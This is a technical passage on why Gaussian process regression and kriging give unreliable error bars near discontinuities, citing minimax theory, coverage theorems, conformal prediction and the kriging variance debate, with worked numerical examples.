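A GP's weights are more elaborate than those of a moving average, and some are negative, so one might hope that a clever enough kernel would avoid this cost. For a fixed kernel and noise level, it cannot do so for every possible location of the jump. The proof covers all linear estimators, which are methods whose prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs,

f̂(x) = φ₁(x)y₁ + … + φₙ(x)yₙ,

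where the weights φᵢ(x) may depend on the training inputs in any way but not on the outputs. The posterior mean k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y has this form.

Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, study piecewise constant functions on an interval, with limits on the number of jumps and their total size. They assume Gaussian noise and inputs drawn uniformly at random from the interval. They show that for any linear estimator, some function in this class gives an expected squared error of at least c/√n, where n is the number of data points and c does not depend on n. The best methods achieve about 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, without knowing where the jumps are. In theory, a deep neural network is one of these methods, assuming that training finds the best possible fit.

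The proof uses the fact that a linear estimator cannot benefit from knowing that there are only a few jumps. If a linear estimator has a squared error of at most 0.01 on each of two functions, its squared error on their average is also at most 0.01. The noise contributes the same amount in every case, because the weights do not depend on the outputs. The systematic error for the average is the average of the two systematic errors. The same bound holds for the average of any number of such functions.

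The average of 100 functions that each jump from 0 to 1, at 100 evenly spaced locations, is a staircase with 100 small steps, which is nearly a straight ramp. Other weighted averages give curves of many other shapes. A linear estimator that performed well on every function with a single jump would have to perform equally well on all of these curves, and this much larger class is too varied for any linear estimator to learn faster than 1/√n. A nonlinear method can look for a single break and fit a flat piece on each side of it. It may do worse on ramps, but that does not matter if the function has only one jump.

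The bound applies to the worst function in the class, so it does not limit an analyst who already knows where the break is. Fitting a separate GP on each side, as in a regression discontinuity study, is still a linear method, and it works well for a jump at that cut-off but would do badly for a jump anywhere else. Linear methods can also work well on smooth functions, because the averaging that blurs a jump removes noise efficiently where there is no jump. Hayakawa and Suzuki note that some of them achieve the best possible rate for smooth functions, and in Polson and Sokolov's experiments, GPs kept an advantage over a neural network on smooth surfaces.

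With more than one input, a jump lies along a boundary, such as a curve in the plane. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), in *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, prove bounds for this case and include GP regression among the linear estimators. Suppose there are two inputs, and both the boundary and the function on either side of it have two bounded derivatives. With n data points, the worst-case squared error of a linear estimator then shrinks no faster than n to the power −2/5, while the best methods reach −2/3, apart from logarithmic factors. At these rates, reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data for the best methods and at least 316 times as much for a linear estimator.

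In *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, Suzuki and Nitanda (2019) extend the comparison to functions whose smoothness varies from place to place, including those with spikes and jumps. They too find that linear estimators learn more slowly than methods that adapt to the varying smoothness.

These theorems do not strictly cover GPs as most people use them, because the posterior mean is linear in the outputs only when the hyperparameters are fixed. If the analyst fits the length scale to the outputs, the weights depend on the outputs too. Imaizumi and Fukumizu discuss this for settings chosen by cross-validation (testing each candidate on held-out examples). They argue that such an estimator cannot beat the same estimator with the best fixed settings, which is linear in most cases. They make this argument in a remark, not a theorem, and it does not cover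 the marginal likelihood. The moving-average calculation above gives it some support, because the error shrank only as 1/√n even with the best possible window for the given J and σ.

A GP with a fitted kernel can still have a small error if one of the kernel's settings is the location of a break, because the best fixed value of that setting is the true location. Some models built for jumps work this way. Fitting an ordinary length scale does not achieve this, because the length scale has to be the same on the flat stretches as at the jump.

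Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, prove a limitation specific to GPs, but their theorem covers only continuous functions with a limit on how steep they can be. These functions are built by applying one function to each input, adding up the results, and applying another function to the sum. With three or more inputs, no GP with a prior mean of zero can learn all such functions at the best possible rate, whatever its kernel. For discontinuities, the paper refers to the earlier results on linear estimators.

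Giordano and colleagues explain what a slow rate means for error bars, and their reasoning carries over to jumps. If the posterior standard deviation is at least as large as the typical error of the posterior mean, the model's uncertainty about the function as a whole can be large enough to reflect its error, but it is much larger than a better method would need. If the standard deviation is smaller, the posterior concentrates on the wrong functions. In the six-point example with a length scale of 1, the standard deviation at the centre of the jump was 0.08, while the posterior mean was wrong by 1 on either side.

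## How reliable are the error bars when the function is rougher than the model assumes?

A function with a jump is an extreme case of one that is rougher than the kernel assumes. Milder cases are more common, such as a function with a sharp peak or a kink modeled with the squared exponential kernel, which assumes infinite smoothness. Several theorems describe how coverage changes in these cases as data accumulate, and what an analyst has to assume to restore it.

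### Coverage that falls to zero

Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, studied a prior very close to the squared exponential, with its scale fitted by marginal likelihood. They worked in the Gaussian white noise model, an idealised version of regression in which the analyst observes the whole curve through noise instead of its values at separate points. Writing the function as a sum of waves turns this into a list of separate measurements,

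Yᵢ = fᵢ + Zᵢ/√n,

where fᵢ is the coefficient of the i-th wave, Zᵢ is standard Gaussian noise, and n corresponds to the number of data points. Waves with a higher i carry finer detail.

The prior gives fᵢ a mean of zero and a variance of e^(−i/a)/a, where a larger a corresponds to a shorter length scale. The posterior variance of fᵢ is then 1/(a e^(i/a) + n). For coarse waves, n is the larger term in the denominator, so the data determine the coefficient and the variance is about 1/n. Beyond a cut-off at about i = a log(n/a), the exponential term is larger, and the posterior mean and variance both drop quickly towards zero. The fit therefore leaves out the finer detail, and the error bars allow for almost none.

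The theorem concerns functions that do have finer detail. Their squared coefficients lie between m/i^(1+2β) and M/i^(1+2β) for every i. Here m and M are positive constants, and a larger β means a smoother function. Hadji and Szabó call these functions self-similar because their fine detail follows the same pattern as their coarse detail. In the cosine basis of their simulations, a function with a single jump halfway along the interval is self-similar with β = 1/2, since its coefficients shrink like 1/i.

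A 95% region for the whole function consists of all curves within a certain overall distance of the posterior mean. Hadji and Szabó proved that if the true function is self-similar, the probability that this region contains it tends to zero as the number of observations, n, grows. The probability still tends to zero if the region is widened by a factor that grows more slowly than √log n.

A rough calculation explains this factor. The waves below the cut-off I contribute about 1/n each to the squared radius of the region, or I/n in total. The posterior mean omits the waves above the cut-off, which adds about 1/I^(2β) to the squared error. The scale a selected by marginal likelihood is slightly too small, so the cut-off is too low and the squared error is about log n times the squared radius. The error is therefore about √log n times the radius, apart from constants. This is over-smoothing,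 as with a visible jump, but the shortfall grows very slowly, with √log n rising from 2.6 for n = 1,000 to 3.7 for n = 1,000,000.

The model does much better on functions that match its assumptions. If a function's coefficients shrink exponentially, as they do for analytic functions, widening the region by a large enough constant makes the region's coverage tend to one.

### Two repairs and a simulation

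Hadji and Szabó propose two repairs. The first multiplies the radius of the region by log n and a constant. The second multiplies the fitted scale a by log n, which shortens the length scale so that the model keeps more of the fine detail. It then widens the region only by a constant. They prove that the second repair works for self-similar functions and that the first works for a larger class.

They also simulated ordinary regression with a squared exponential kernel. The true function was continuous, with a sharp peak at x = 0.3188, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.71. They generated 100 data sets of each size and counted how often the 95% interval contained the function at three inputs.

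| Method | Data points | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at the peak | Coverage at x = 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 100 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Standard fit | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Widened by log n | 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Widened by log n | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Adjusted scale | 100 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
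| Adjusted scale | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The standard intervals worked well at x = 0.75 but almost never contained the top of the peak at x = 0.25. Ten times as much data halved their width and made coverage at the peak worse. Hadji and Szabó prefer the adjusted scale to widening the intervals by log n, which makes them very long everywhere. But the adjusted intervals still missed the peak at least half the time. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the function as a whole and not its value at one input.

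In their plots, a Matérn kernel also followed the function better than the standard fit, but they left this kernel out of the coverage counts because it took too long to compute.

### Why no interval can adapt to every function

Both repairs assume something about detail too fine for the data to show. Hadji and Szabó explain that such an assumption is unavoidable because of a well-known impossibility result, which applies to both Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods.

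With n data points, the best achievable error for functions of smoothness β shrinks like n^(−β/(1+2β)). Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 points reduces it tenfold for β = 1 and about sixteenfold for β = 2. In general, when β is unknown, no method can produce intervals that both shrink at the best rate for whichever β is correct and keep their coverage for every function.

Suppose an analyst takes 1,000 evenly spread measurements between 0 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 1. If the function is constant, the average of the measurements has a 95% interval of ±0.06. If the function is constant except for a bump 0.2 high and 0.01 wide, only about ten measurements fall on the bump. Their average has a standard error of 0.32, so the data look much the same with the bump as without it. To cover the top of any such bump, the intervals would have to extend 0.2 above the average at every input,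 even when the function is constant. Intervals of ±0.06 are therefore only justified if the analyst can rule out such bumps in advance.

A GP with a fitted scale can predict with close to the best possible accuracy even when β is unknown, but we cannot tell from the data how large the remaining error is. Averaging over the hyperparameters instead of maximising over them does not avoid the impossibility result either.

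The assumption behind the logarithmic widening is called the polished tail condition. For every N above some starting value N₀, it requires that

f²_N + f²_(N+1) + … ≤ L₀ (f²_N + … + f²_(ρN)),

where L₀ and ρ are fixed constants. The sum on the left covers all detail finer than a certain level, and the sum on the right covers only the next block of waves. The detail that the noise hides must therefore not be much stronger than the detail just above it in scale. A smooth curve with a strong ripple at some much finer scale violates the condition. Hadji and Szabó argue that the condition is mild, and for many functions it is reasonable, but data too coarse to show the ripple cannot confirm its absence.

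### A guarantee that depends on the norm

With noise-free data, there is a bound on the error that involves no probability at all:

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ s(x).

The kernel defines a norm ‖f‖, a single number that measures how large and how rough the function f is. If an engineer knows that ‖f‖ is at most B, then the band m(x) ± B s(x) is certain to contain f at every input x, where m is the posterior mean and s is the posterior standard deviation for a kernel with an amplitude of 1. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, note that s(x) is exactly the worst error at x among all functions with a norm of at most 1.

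A jump makes this guarantee useless, because its norm has no limit. For any function with a finite norm, the difference between its values at two inputs a distance d apart satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2k(d)),

where k(d) is the correlation at that distance. This follows from the reproducing property, which makes each value of f an inner product between f and the kernel. For the squared exponential, the square root is at most d/ℓ. A function that climbs by J across a gap d must therefore have

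‖f‖ ≥ Jℓ/d.

With J = 2 and ℓ = 1, the norm is at least 20 if the function climbs over a distance d = 0.1, and at least 200 if d = 0.01. An actual jump has d = 0, so no finite B is large enough. A rougher kernel only slows this growth. For the roughest Matérn kernel, the same argument gives ‖f‖ ≥ J√(ℓ/2d). This bound is 14 instead of 200 at d = 0.01, but it also grows without limit as d shrinks.

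Journey times on the ring road climb steeply but continuously, so they could have a finite norm. But to choose B, the planner would have to know how steep the climb is, which is what the planner wants to be warned about.

The training data set a lower limit on the true function's norm but no upper limit. Of all functions that pass through the training points, the posterior mean has the smallest norm, which equals √(yᵀK⁻¹y) for a kernel with an amplitude of 1. In the six-point example with ℓ = 1, this is 2.95, so the true function's norm could be 2.95 or any larger value. Setting B to 2.95 gives a band of ±0.24 at the centre of the jump, where the function jumps between −1 and 1.

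### What fitting the amplitude achieves

In practice, analysts usually multiply s(x) by a fitted amplitude instead of a known bound. Karvonen and colleagues build their analysis on a simple formula for the amplitude that maximises the marginal likelihood. With N noise-free points it is

â = ‖m‖/√N.

In the six-point example this gives a multiplier of 1.2 on s(x), which widens the 95% interval at the centre of the jump from ±0.16 to ±0.19. The multiplier would have to be about 12 for the interval to reach the true values.

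Fitting the amplitude gives some protection. If the true function is rougher than the kernel assumes, the norm of the posterior mean keeps growing as points are added, and the fitted amplitude can grow with it. Karvonen and colleagues proved that, for Matérn-type kernels and N evenly spread points, the error can outgrow the standard deviation by a factor of at most about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the mismatch in smoothness. With a fixed amplitude, their bound for estimating the function's integral grows as a higher power of N when the mismatch is large. They also found some numerical evidence that the true overconfidence is smaller than √N. Their results apply when only the amplitude is fitted, not when the length scale is fitted too.

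These theorems also require more smoothness than a function with a jump has, but for the roughest Matérn kernel we can calculate the error bars directly. Suppose a function is flat except for one step of height J, and an analyst evaluates it at N evenly spaced points much closer together than the length scale. In the middle of the gap that contains the step, the posterior standard deviation with the fitted amplitude is about J/(2√N). The posterior mean there is halfway between the two levels, so the error is J/2, or about √N standard deviations. That is 10 standard deviations with 100 points and 100 with 10,000. Adding points narrows the gap but makes the error bars inside it less reliable.

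*On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (Wang, 2020) shows that intervals with a fitted amplitude can fail even when the function has a finite norm and is therefore smoother than a typical draw from the prior. The guarantee multiplies s(x) by ‖f‖, but the fitted amplitude is at most ‖f‖/√n, because the posterior mean's norm is no larger than the function's. Wang proved that for every n, some function with norm at most 1 has a largest error, relative to the interval's width, of at least a constant times √n. The function may differ with n, so this result is compatible with the milder behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues saw for fixed functions.

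An obvious fix is to use ‖m‖ itself as the amplitude, without dividing by √n. Wang proved that, for a class of especially smooth functions, the error then stays within a constant multiple of the interval's width once n is large enough. In the six-point example, this again gives a multiplier of 2.95, which is a quarter of what the jump requires.

When the data are noisy, the analyst has to choose how strongly to smooth, which means trading accurate predictions against reliable intervals. Wang proved that only one rate of smoothing gives the best possible predictions as the number of data points grows. At that rate, the intervals are too short for functions whose norm has no known limit. Smoothing less tends to make the intervals more reliable, because noise then makes up more of the error and the intervals account for noise, but it makes the predictions less accurate.

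### Resizing intervals from held-out errors

Conformal prediction, which Lawal and colleagues used to resize a GP's error bars on held-out data, does not assume the kernel is right. Jaber, Blot and colleagues applied it to GPs in 2025. For each training point, their method fits a GP to the others, predicts the omitted output and divides the error by the posterior standard deviation there. If these ratios are often around 4, the intervals need to extend about 4 standard deviations on either side, regardless of the Gaussian formula. The corrected intervals still widen away from the data because each is a multiple of the GP's standard deviation.

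The documentation of MAPIE, an open-source Python library for conformal prediction, reproduces Jaber et al.'s core experiment on a page titled *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Gaussian Process Surrogates, Jaber et al. (2025)*. The true function is −x for x < 1 and sin(x) for x ≥ 1, so it jumps from −1 to 0.84 at x = 1. The experiment uses 100 evenly spaced inputs between −10 and 10, with ten chosen at random for training and the other 90 used for testing. The GP has a squared exponential kernel with a fitted length scale and amplitude.

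| Nominal 90% intervals | Share of 90 test points covered |
|---|---|
| GP | 33.3% |
| Conformal, from errors divided by the GP's standard deviation | 95.6% |
| Conformal, from plain errors | 90.0% |

The GP's intervals missed 60 of the 90 test points. The jump alone cannot explain this, because on average only about nine test points lie between neighbouring training points, so most of the misses must have been where the function is smooth. Ten training points are very few for fitting a length scale and amplitude, and the same length scale has to fit both a straight line and a sine wave. The experiment therefore shows that conformal prediction can repair badly fitted error bars, but it is weak evidence about jumps.

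The guarantee also concerns average coverage, so the corrected intervals may still miss every point near the jump. Held-out errors mostly reflect regions with many training points, and if none of those points reveals a break, there is no error to use in correcting the intervals for it.

### When the test inputs come from elsewhere

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that the training and test examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new example's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the held-out errors, so it exceeds their 90th percentile only about 10% of the time. If the test inputs come from a different region, exchangeability no longer holds, and the new errors may all be larger than the held-out ones. Lawal and colleagues' conformal GP lost much of its coverage under hard shift.

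Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, replace equal probabilities with weights. In the most common case, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs does not. Each old example is then weighted in proportion to how many times as common such inputs are in the new data as in the old. If hot days are three times as common in the test period as in the training period, errors from hot days count three times as much. Analysts usually have to estimate the weights, so the method can also take an upper and lower limit for each weight and widen the result to allow for every combination of weights within those limits.

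Three types of conformal method were tested on simulated data with five input variables and a shift in the inputs. Without weights, nominal 90% intervals covered 83% to 88% of the test outputs. Coverage rose to 91% to 94% with estimated weights, and to 95% to 97% when the method also allowed for errors in those weights.

Weights can only help if the old data include some examples like the new ones. If a new input lies far outside the training range, almost all the weight falls on the new example itself, whose output is unknown, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. This is correct, but the interval is just as wide where the function continues smoothly as where it jumps. Weights based only on the inputs also do not correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, and the analyst has to wait for new outputs to detect it.

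In *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, Chen and Ferson (2026) instead make the correction depend on distance from the training data. They measure the model's errors on calibration points at various distances, including many near the edge of the data, and fit an upper and a lower curve that enclose these errors. The correction follows the midpoint between the two curves inside the training range and the upper curve beyond it. The method works with any model, but they tested it only on neural networks, not on GPs.

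On eight public data sets, with the points furthest from the centre of the data held out for testing, the resulting bounds covered essentially every output but were often too wide to be useful. Their average width on the held-out points ranged from 1.2 times the range containing the middle 90% of the outputs, on yacht data, to 242 times on naval data. On power plant data it was 75 times. One of the two standard methods compared, which averages over many possible neural networks, already covered at least 89% of the held-out points on every data set.

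Chen and Ferson's correction assumes that errors beyond the data continue the pattern in the calibration points. This can work well for a smooth function. With 40 noisy points from a cubic curve between −4 and 4, their bounds contained the curve all the way to −8 and 8. But on the ring road, the calibration points would come from quiet months, when the errors are small at every level of traffic, so the upper curve fitted to them would not show how far wrong the forecast could be in a jam.

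## Can the error bars warn of a jump that no training point shows?

No method that computes its error bars from the training data alone, whether or not it is a GP, can single out a jump that those data do not show. The proof takes a few lines.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose two neighbouring boreholes both reach barren rock. The rock between them may also be barren, or it may contain a vein of rich ore that touches neither borehole. The engineer has the same two positions and measurements in either case, so a procedure that computes error bars from these numbers gives the same error bars. They may be wide, but they cannot be wide only when there is a vein.

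The same holds for any two functions that have equal values at every training input. Measurement noise does not change this, because the noisy outputs then have the same distribution under either function. If an analyst uses any rule to decide when the error bars count as a warning, then

P(warning | hidden jump) = P(warning | no jump).

The rule's hit rate equals its false-alarm rate. If it warns in 90% of the cases with a hidden jump, it also warns in 90% of the matching cases without one.

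Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies the prior odds between the two worlds by how much more probable the data are in one than in the other. Here the data are equally probable in both, so the odds do not change. With the squared exponential kernel, which produces only smooth functions, the world with the jump has probability zero both before and after the data are seen. A prior that makes jumps more likely would give that world a higher probability, but that probability would be the same whether or not the jump was there.

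The data do rule out many other worlds, such as those in which the vein crosses a borehole. Information from other sources can also distinguish between the two that remain. A geologist may know that veins are common in this kind of rock, and a heat pump's manual may give the temperature at which the backup heater switches on.

### A worked example with two points

Take two noise-free training points at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, both with output 0, and a GP with a squared exponential kernel, an amplitude of 1 and a length scale of 1. The posterior mean is 0 everywhere. At the midpoint, each training point has a covariance of exp(−0.125) = 0.88 with the unknown value, and the two training points have a covariance of exp(−0.5) = 0.61 with each other. The formula for the variance gives

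variance = 1 − 2 × 0.88² / (1 + 0.61) = 0.03,

so the standard deviation is 0.17. In the smooth world, the function is 0 everywhere. In the other world, it jumps to 1 at x = −0.25 and back to 0 at x = 0.25. This hidden plateau lies 5.7 standard deviations from the mean. The model gives a value at least that far from 0 a probability of about one in 100 million, and it gives the same probability in the world where the plateau exists.

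The next table extends the calculation beyond the data. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the function would be from the posterior mean if it had jumped to 1 or to 10 at that input.

| Input x | Standard deviation | 95% band | Function at 1 | Function at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 0.17 | ±0.35 | 5.7 | 57 |
| 0.6 (just past the edge) | 0.07 | ±0.14 | 14.5 | 145 |
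| 1.0 | 0.39 | ±0.78 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | ±1.48 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | ±2.00 | 1.0 | 10 |

At x = 1.5 and x = 3.5, a jump to 1 stays inside the band and a jump to 10 does not. The band is the same width whether the function jumps to 1, jumps to 10 or does not jump. Whether it contains the function depends on the size of the jump relative to the amplitude, which the analyst chose or fitted without seeing the jump. Just past the edge, the band is so narrow that even the jump to 1 lies far outside it.

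### What the error bar reflects in each situation

For a gap jump, the error bar reflects the width of the gap. The two-point example had equal outputs on both sides, but the householder's readings differ across the gap because the heat pump uses more electricity at −15 °C than on mild days. If we change the example's output at x = 0.5 to 1, the standard deviation at the midpoint is still 0.17, the mean becomes 0.55, and the 95% band runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. A function that makes the whole change in a single step is at either 0 or 1 there, outside the band. The householder can tell from the readings how much electricity use changed across the gap, but not whether it changed gradually or at a single temperature.

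When a jump lies beyond the range of the training data, the error bar there grows with distance from the last training points, up to the ceiling set by the amplitude. The planner's forecast for the ring road becomes less certain as traffic grows beyond the recorded levels, and it would do so by the same amount if the road had a spare lane and no jam ever formed.

If the function has changed since the training data were collected, the error bar can be narrowest where the prediction is wrong. In kriging, the estimation variance is zero at the observation points (Putti, 2003). In the example, the error bar at x = 0.5 has no width, so if the function there has since moved from 0 to 0.1, the true value is outside it. With noisy measurements the error bar keeps some width, but repeated measurements narrow it. Suppose the ice-cream kiosk has records of 100 days at 25 °C, with average sales of 200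 and a day-to-day standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation for the average at that temperature is then at most 2, and the 95% interval for a single day's sales runs from about 160 to 240. After the rival opens, sales drop to 100, far below that interval. If the model also uses the date, its error bars widen for all future days, whether or not a rival opens.

The two-worlds argument does not apply when the training data show the jump, because the outputs on either side distinguish a function with a jump from a flat one. A method could therefore use those outputs to widen its error bars near the jump. A standard GP with fixed hyperparameters does not, because its variance formula does not depend on the outputs.

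In all four situations, the error bar of a standard GP depends on distance from the data and never on the jump itself.

### The kriging variance debate

Geostatisticians noticed long ago that the formula for their kriging variance, which corresponds to the posterior variance of a GP, does not contain the outputs. *Kriging and Gaussian Process Interpolation for Georeferenced Data Augmentation* (2025) notes that they usually work with a variogram instead of a kernel. The variogram gives half the expected squared difference between the values at two sites as a function of their separation.

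In 1989, André Journel and Mario Rossi argued that the kriging variance only ranks configurations of data under a given variogram. They wrote that it is generally not a measure of local accuracy because it does not depend on the measured values. Goovaerts (1998), in *Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, a post to the mailing list AI-Geostats, agreed that people often misuse it as a measure of reliability. This use assumes that errors are equally variable wherever the data have the same layout, which is rarely true because measurements usually vary more in some parts of a site than in others. He added that using the kriging variance to guide further sampling only leads to places with few samples, which can be found without geostatistics.

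The Northern Miner's *Guest Column* (1992), a more hostile critique, came close to describing a gap jump. It argued that kriging creates ore grades between drill holes, in ground where discontinuities are bound to occur, and so inflates expectations that the ore continues from one hole to the next. The column is a polemic, but the two-point example supports this charge, because its model gives almost no probability to a change that the data leave possible.

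The kriging variance also had defenders. In a later discussion on the same mailing list, the mining engineer Gustavo Pilger repeated that the variance ignores local variability, and recommended conditional simulation instead. This means drawing many random functions that agree with the measurements and looking at how widely they spread at each site. Edzer Pebesma replied that this gains nothing in the Gaussian case: with enough simulations, their average equals the kriging estimate and their variance equals the kriging variance. In his view, the kriging variance is a perfect measure of uncertainty as long as a stationary model represents the data well, and Journel and Rossi had overstated their case. He referred readers to Heuvelink and Pebesma (2002), *Is the ordinary kriging variance a proper measure of interpolation error?*

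Rossi objected that estimation errors usually depend on the sample values, so the kriging variance cannot give intervals for individual points unless the errors are Gaussian. Pebesma answered that this exception was his point. He wrote that people should realise what they are assuming but decide for themselves.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how often the stationary Gaussian model is good enough. If the model is exactly right, the outputs contain no further information about the size of the error, so an error measure can ignore them. If it is wrong in a way that the measurements show, such as greater variability in one part of a mine, a measure that uses the outputs can do better. A hidden jump also makes the model wrong, but the measurements do not show it, so the critics' remedies cannot warn of it either.

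### Yamamoto's alternative

Jorge Yamamoto proposed the best-known of these remedies, called the interpolation variance. Rocha and Yamamoto (2000), in *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, define it as

S² = λ₁(z₁ − z∗)² + … + λₙ(zₙ − z∗)².

Here z₁ to zₙ are the measurements near the site, z∗ is the kriging estimate at the site, and λ₁ to λₙ are the weights that ordinary kriging gives to the measurements. Ordinary kriging treats the mean as unknown and makes the weights add up to one, so S² is the weighted average of the squared differences between the nearby measurements and the estimate. It is large where nearby measurements differ widely from each other.

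This works well for a jump that the training data show. With outputs of 0 and 1 at the two training points, the weights at the midpoint are both 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 and S is also 0.5. A band of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and contains both levels, whereas the standard GP's band contained neither.

When both outputs are 0, however, the estimate and both differences are also 0, so S is 0 at every input, including the midpoint and x = 3.5, with or without the hidden plateau. The kriging variance would at least give a wide band far from the data. If the weights are positive, S cannot exceed half the difference between the highest and lowest nearby measurements, so it does not keep growing with distance from the data.

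Some weights can be negative. At x = 1.5, one length scale past the edge, ordinary kriging with the kernel from the example gives a weight of 1.10 to the nearer point and −0.10 to the other. If the nearer output is 1 and the other is 0, S² is about −0.11, but a variance cannot be negative. Skoien's *kriging and simulation with alternative kriging variance*, the documentation of an R function for the method, describes the usual correction, which adds the size of the most negative weight to every weight and then rescales them. Here this leaves all the weight on the nearer point, so S becomes 0. Two points are an extreme case, but the example shows that the interpolation variance can lose the information about distance that the kriging variance contains.

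Rocha and Yamamoto compared the kriging and interpolation standard deviations at the Capanema iron mine in Brazil, which had nearly 7,000 drill holes on a regular grid 28.8 metres apart. They left out each hole in turn, estimated its iron and silica content from its neighbours, and compared the estimate with the measurement. Because the grid was regular, the kriging standard deviations fell into three to five classes, and they did not correlate with the actual errors. The interpolation standard deviation correlated reasonably well with the errors. It was small in rich ore, where the iron content can vary little because it is close to its chemical limit of 69.9%, and larger in poorer ore.

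Nominal 95% intervals from the kriging variance contained 82% of the measurements for both iron and silica, compared with 61% and 65% for the interpolation variance. The paper attributes this to the kriging intervals usually being wider. Rocha and Yamamoto also divided each standard deviation by the square root of the number of samples, as one would for the average of independent measurements, which tends to make both kinds of interval too short. The correlations are therefore more informative than the coverage figures. They are good evidence that the outputs help to locate variable ground in a densely drilled mine, where the samples show the variability.

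Goovaerts suggested two other ways to use the outputs. One is to rescale the variogram in each neighbourhood to match the variance of the measurements there, and the other is cross-validation, as at Capanema. When both outputs are 0, the local variance is zero and predicting each point from the other gives no error, so neither method gives any sign of a jump in either world.

### Is a wide error bar enough?

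Arguably, an error bar does not have to identify a jump to be useful. If it is wide wherever the analyst lacks data, it gives a reason for caution where a jump could go undetected.

Wider gaps between training points are more likely to contain jumps, so error bars that widen with the gap can give some warning. Suppose that faults cross a survey line at random, one every 10 kilometres on average. A 1-kilometre gap then contains at least one fault with a probability of 9.5%, and a 100-metre gap with a probability of 1%. The error bars would rank the wider gap as riskier, but ranking the gaps by length alone would give the same order.

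The band's width is harder to justify. In the two-point example, the band would need an amplitude of 2.9 instead of 1 to reach the plateau at 1, which would widen it to ±5.7 at x = 3.5. A plateau at 10 would require an amplitude of 29 and a band of ±57. A large enough jump can exceed any finite band while fitting the same data, so the analyst has to get a limit on jump size from outside the data. At Capanema, the chemistry of the ore limits iron content to between 0% and 69.9%. An interval that wide would contain the true value at every point in the mine, but it would be useless for deciding where to dig.

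Wide error bars also cause false alarms. Suppose a mine has 1,000 equally wide gaps between boreholes, the measurements around all the gaps look alike, and 20 of the gaps contain a vein. Error bars wide enough to cover a vein give 1,000 warnings, 980 of them false. Narrow error bars give no warnings and miss all 20 veins. If the engineer has money to drill in 100 gaps, using the error bars to choose them is no better than choosing at random, which would find two veins on average.

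Some models give wide error bars even where the function is flat. *Computer emulation with non-stationary Gaussian processes* (2013) fitted several models to ten evenly spaced points from a function that steps from 0 to 1. One of them, a treed GP, divides the inputs into regions and fits a separate GP in each. Its uncertainty was large over the whole range, yet one set of diagnostics suggested that it was still too small at the jump. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the squared exponential kernel achieved full coverage on the naval data, but its error bars were also wide where the function was flat.

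### Do fitted hyperparameters help?

Another reply is that the outputs do affect the error bars in practice, because analysts fit the hyperparameters to the outputs. The fit can carry information from one part of the input space to another. If a function jumps many times where it was measured, the fitted length scale will be short and the error bars will be wide in every gap, which is sensible because such a function may well jump in the gaps too.

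But the fitted values are also computed from the training data, so they are the same in both worlds. When the training outputs vary little, fitting also narrows the error bars. In the two-point example, both outputs are 0, so the amplitude that maximises the marginal likelihood is 0. The error bars then have zero width everywhere, even at x = 3.5, where the fixed amplitude gave ±2.

Averaging over the amplitude avoids this collapse. Suppose the analyst starts with a standard prior for the squared amplitude that counts as much as three earlier observations with a variance of 1. The prediction then follows a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than a Gaussian. After the two outputs of 0, the probability that the value at the midpoint is as far out as the plateau rises from one in 100 million to about one in 1,400. A user who sees only the 95% band would not notice this change, because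 the band is still about ±0.35.

This gain comes from the prior, not the outputs. With more calm data, the band shrinks. It extends about 2.0 times s(x) on either side after two outputs of 0 and about 1.0 times s(x) after ten, where s(x) is the standard deviation for an amplitude of 1. This shrinkage would be reasonable if the calm points were representative of the whole function, but they contain no information about whether they are.

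### Does closer sampling find the jump?

The most practical reply is to collect more data. Measuring inside the plateau distinguishes the two worlds, which no analysis of the old data can do. Evenly spaced measurements along a line will include at least one on any plateau wider than the spacing.

Random sampling gives a similar assurance. If a region with different behaviour contains 1% of the inputs that occur in practice, the probability that 300 randomly chosen inputs all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An analyst who would recognise the different behaviour on sight, and sees none in 300 such measurements, can therefore be fairly confident that any hidden region contains less than 1% of the inputs. If future inputs come from the same distribution, this limits how often a hidden jump can make the predictions wrong, but not how large the errors can be.

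Closer sampling also narrows the error bars in the gaps that remain. If the analyst adds a third training point at x = 0 and its output is also 0, the standard deviation halfway between neighbouring points falls from 0.17 to 0.02. A narrower plateau of height 1 could still fit between the points, but it would now lie more than 50 standard deviations from the mean.

With many inputs, searching for a jump takes too many measurements. The robot arm in Rasmussen and Williams's example has 21 inputs. Dividing the range of each input into halves gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, boxes, and a jump could be confined to any one of them. The 44,484 training examples can fall in at most about 2% of these boxes. A real arm probably never enters most of them, so the problem is smaller in practice as long as the arm keeps to its usual movements.

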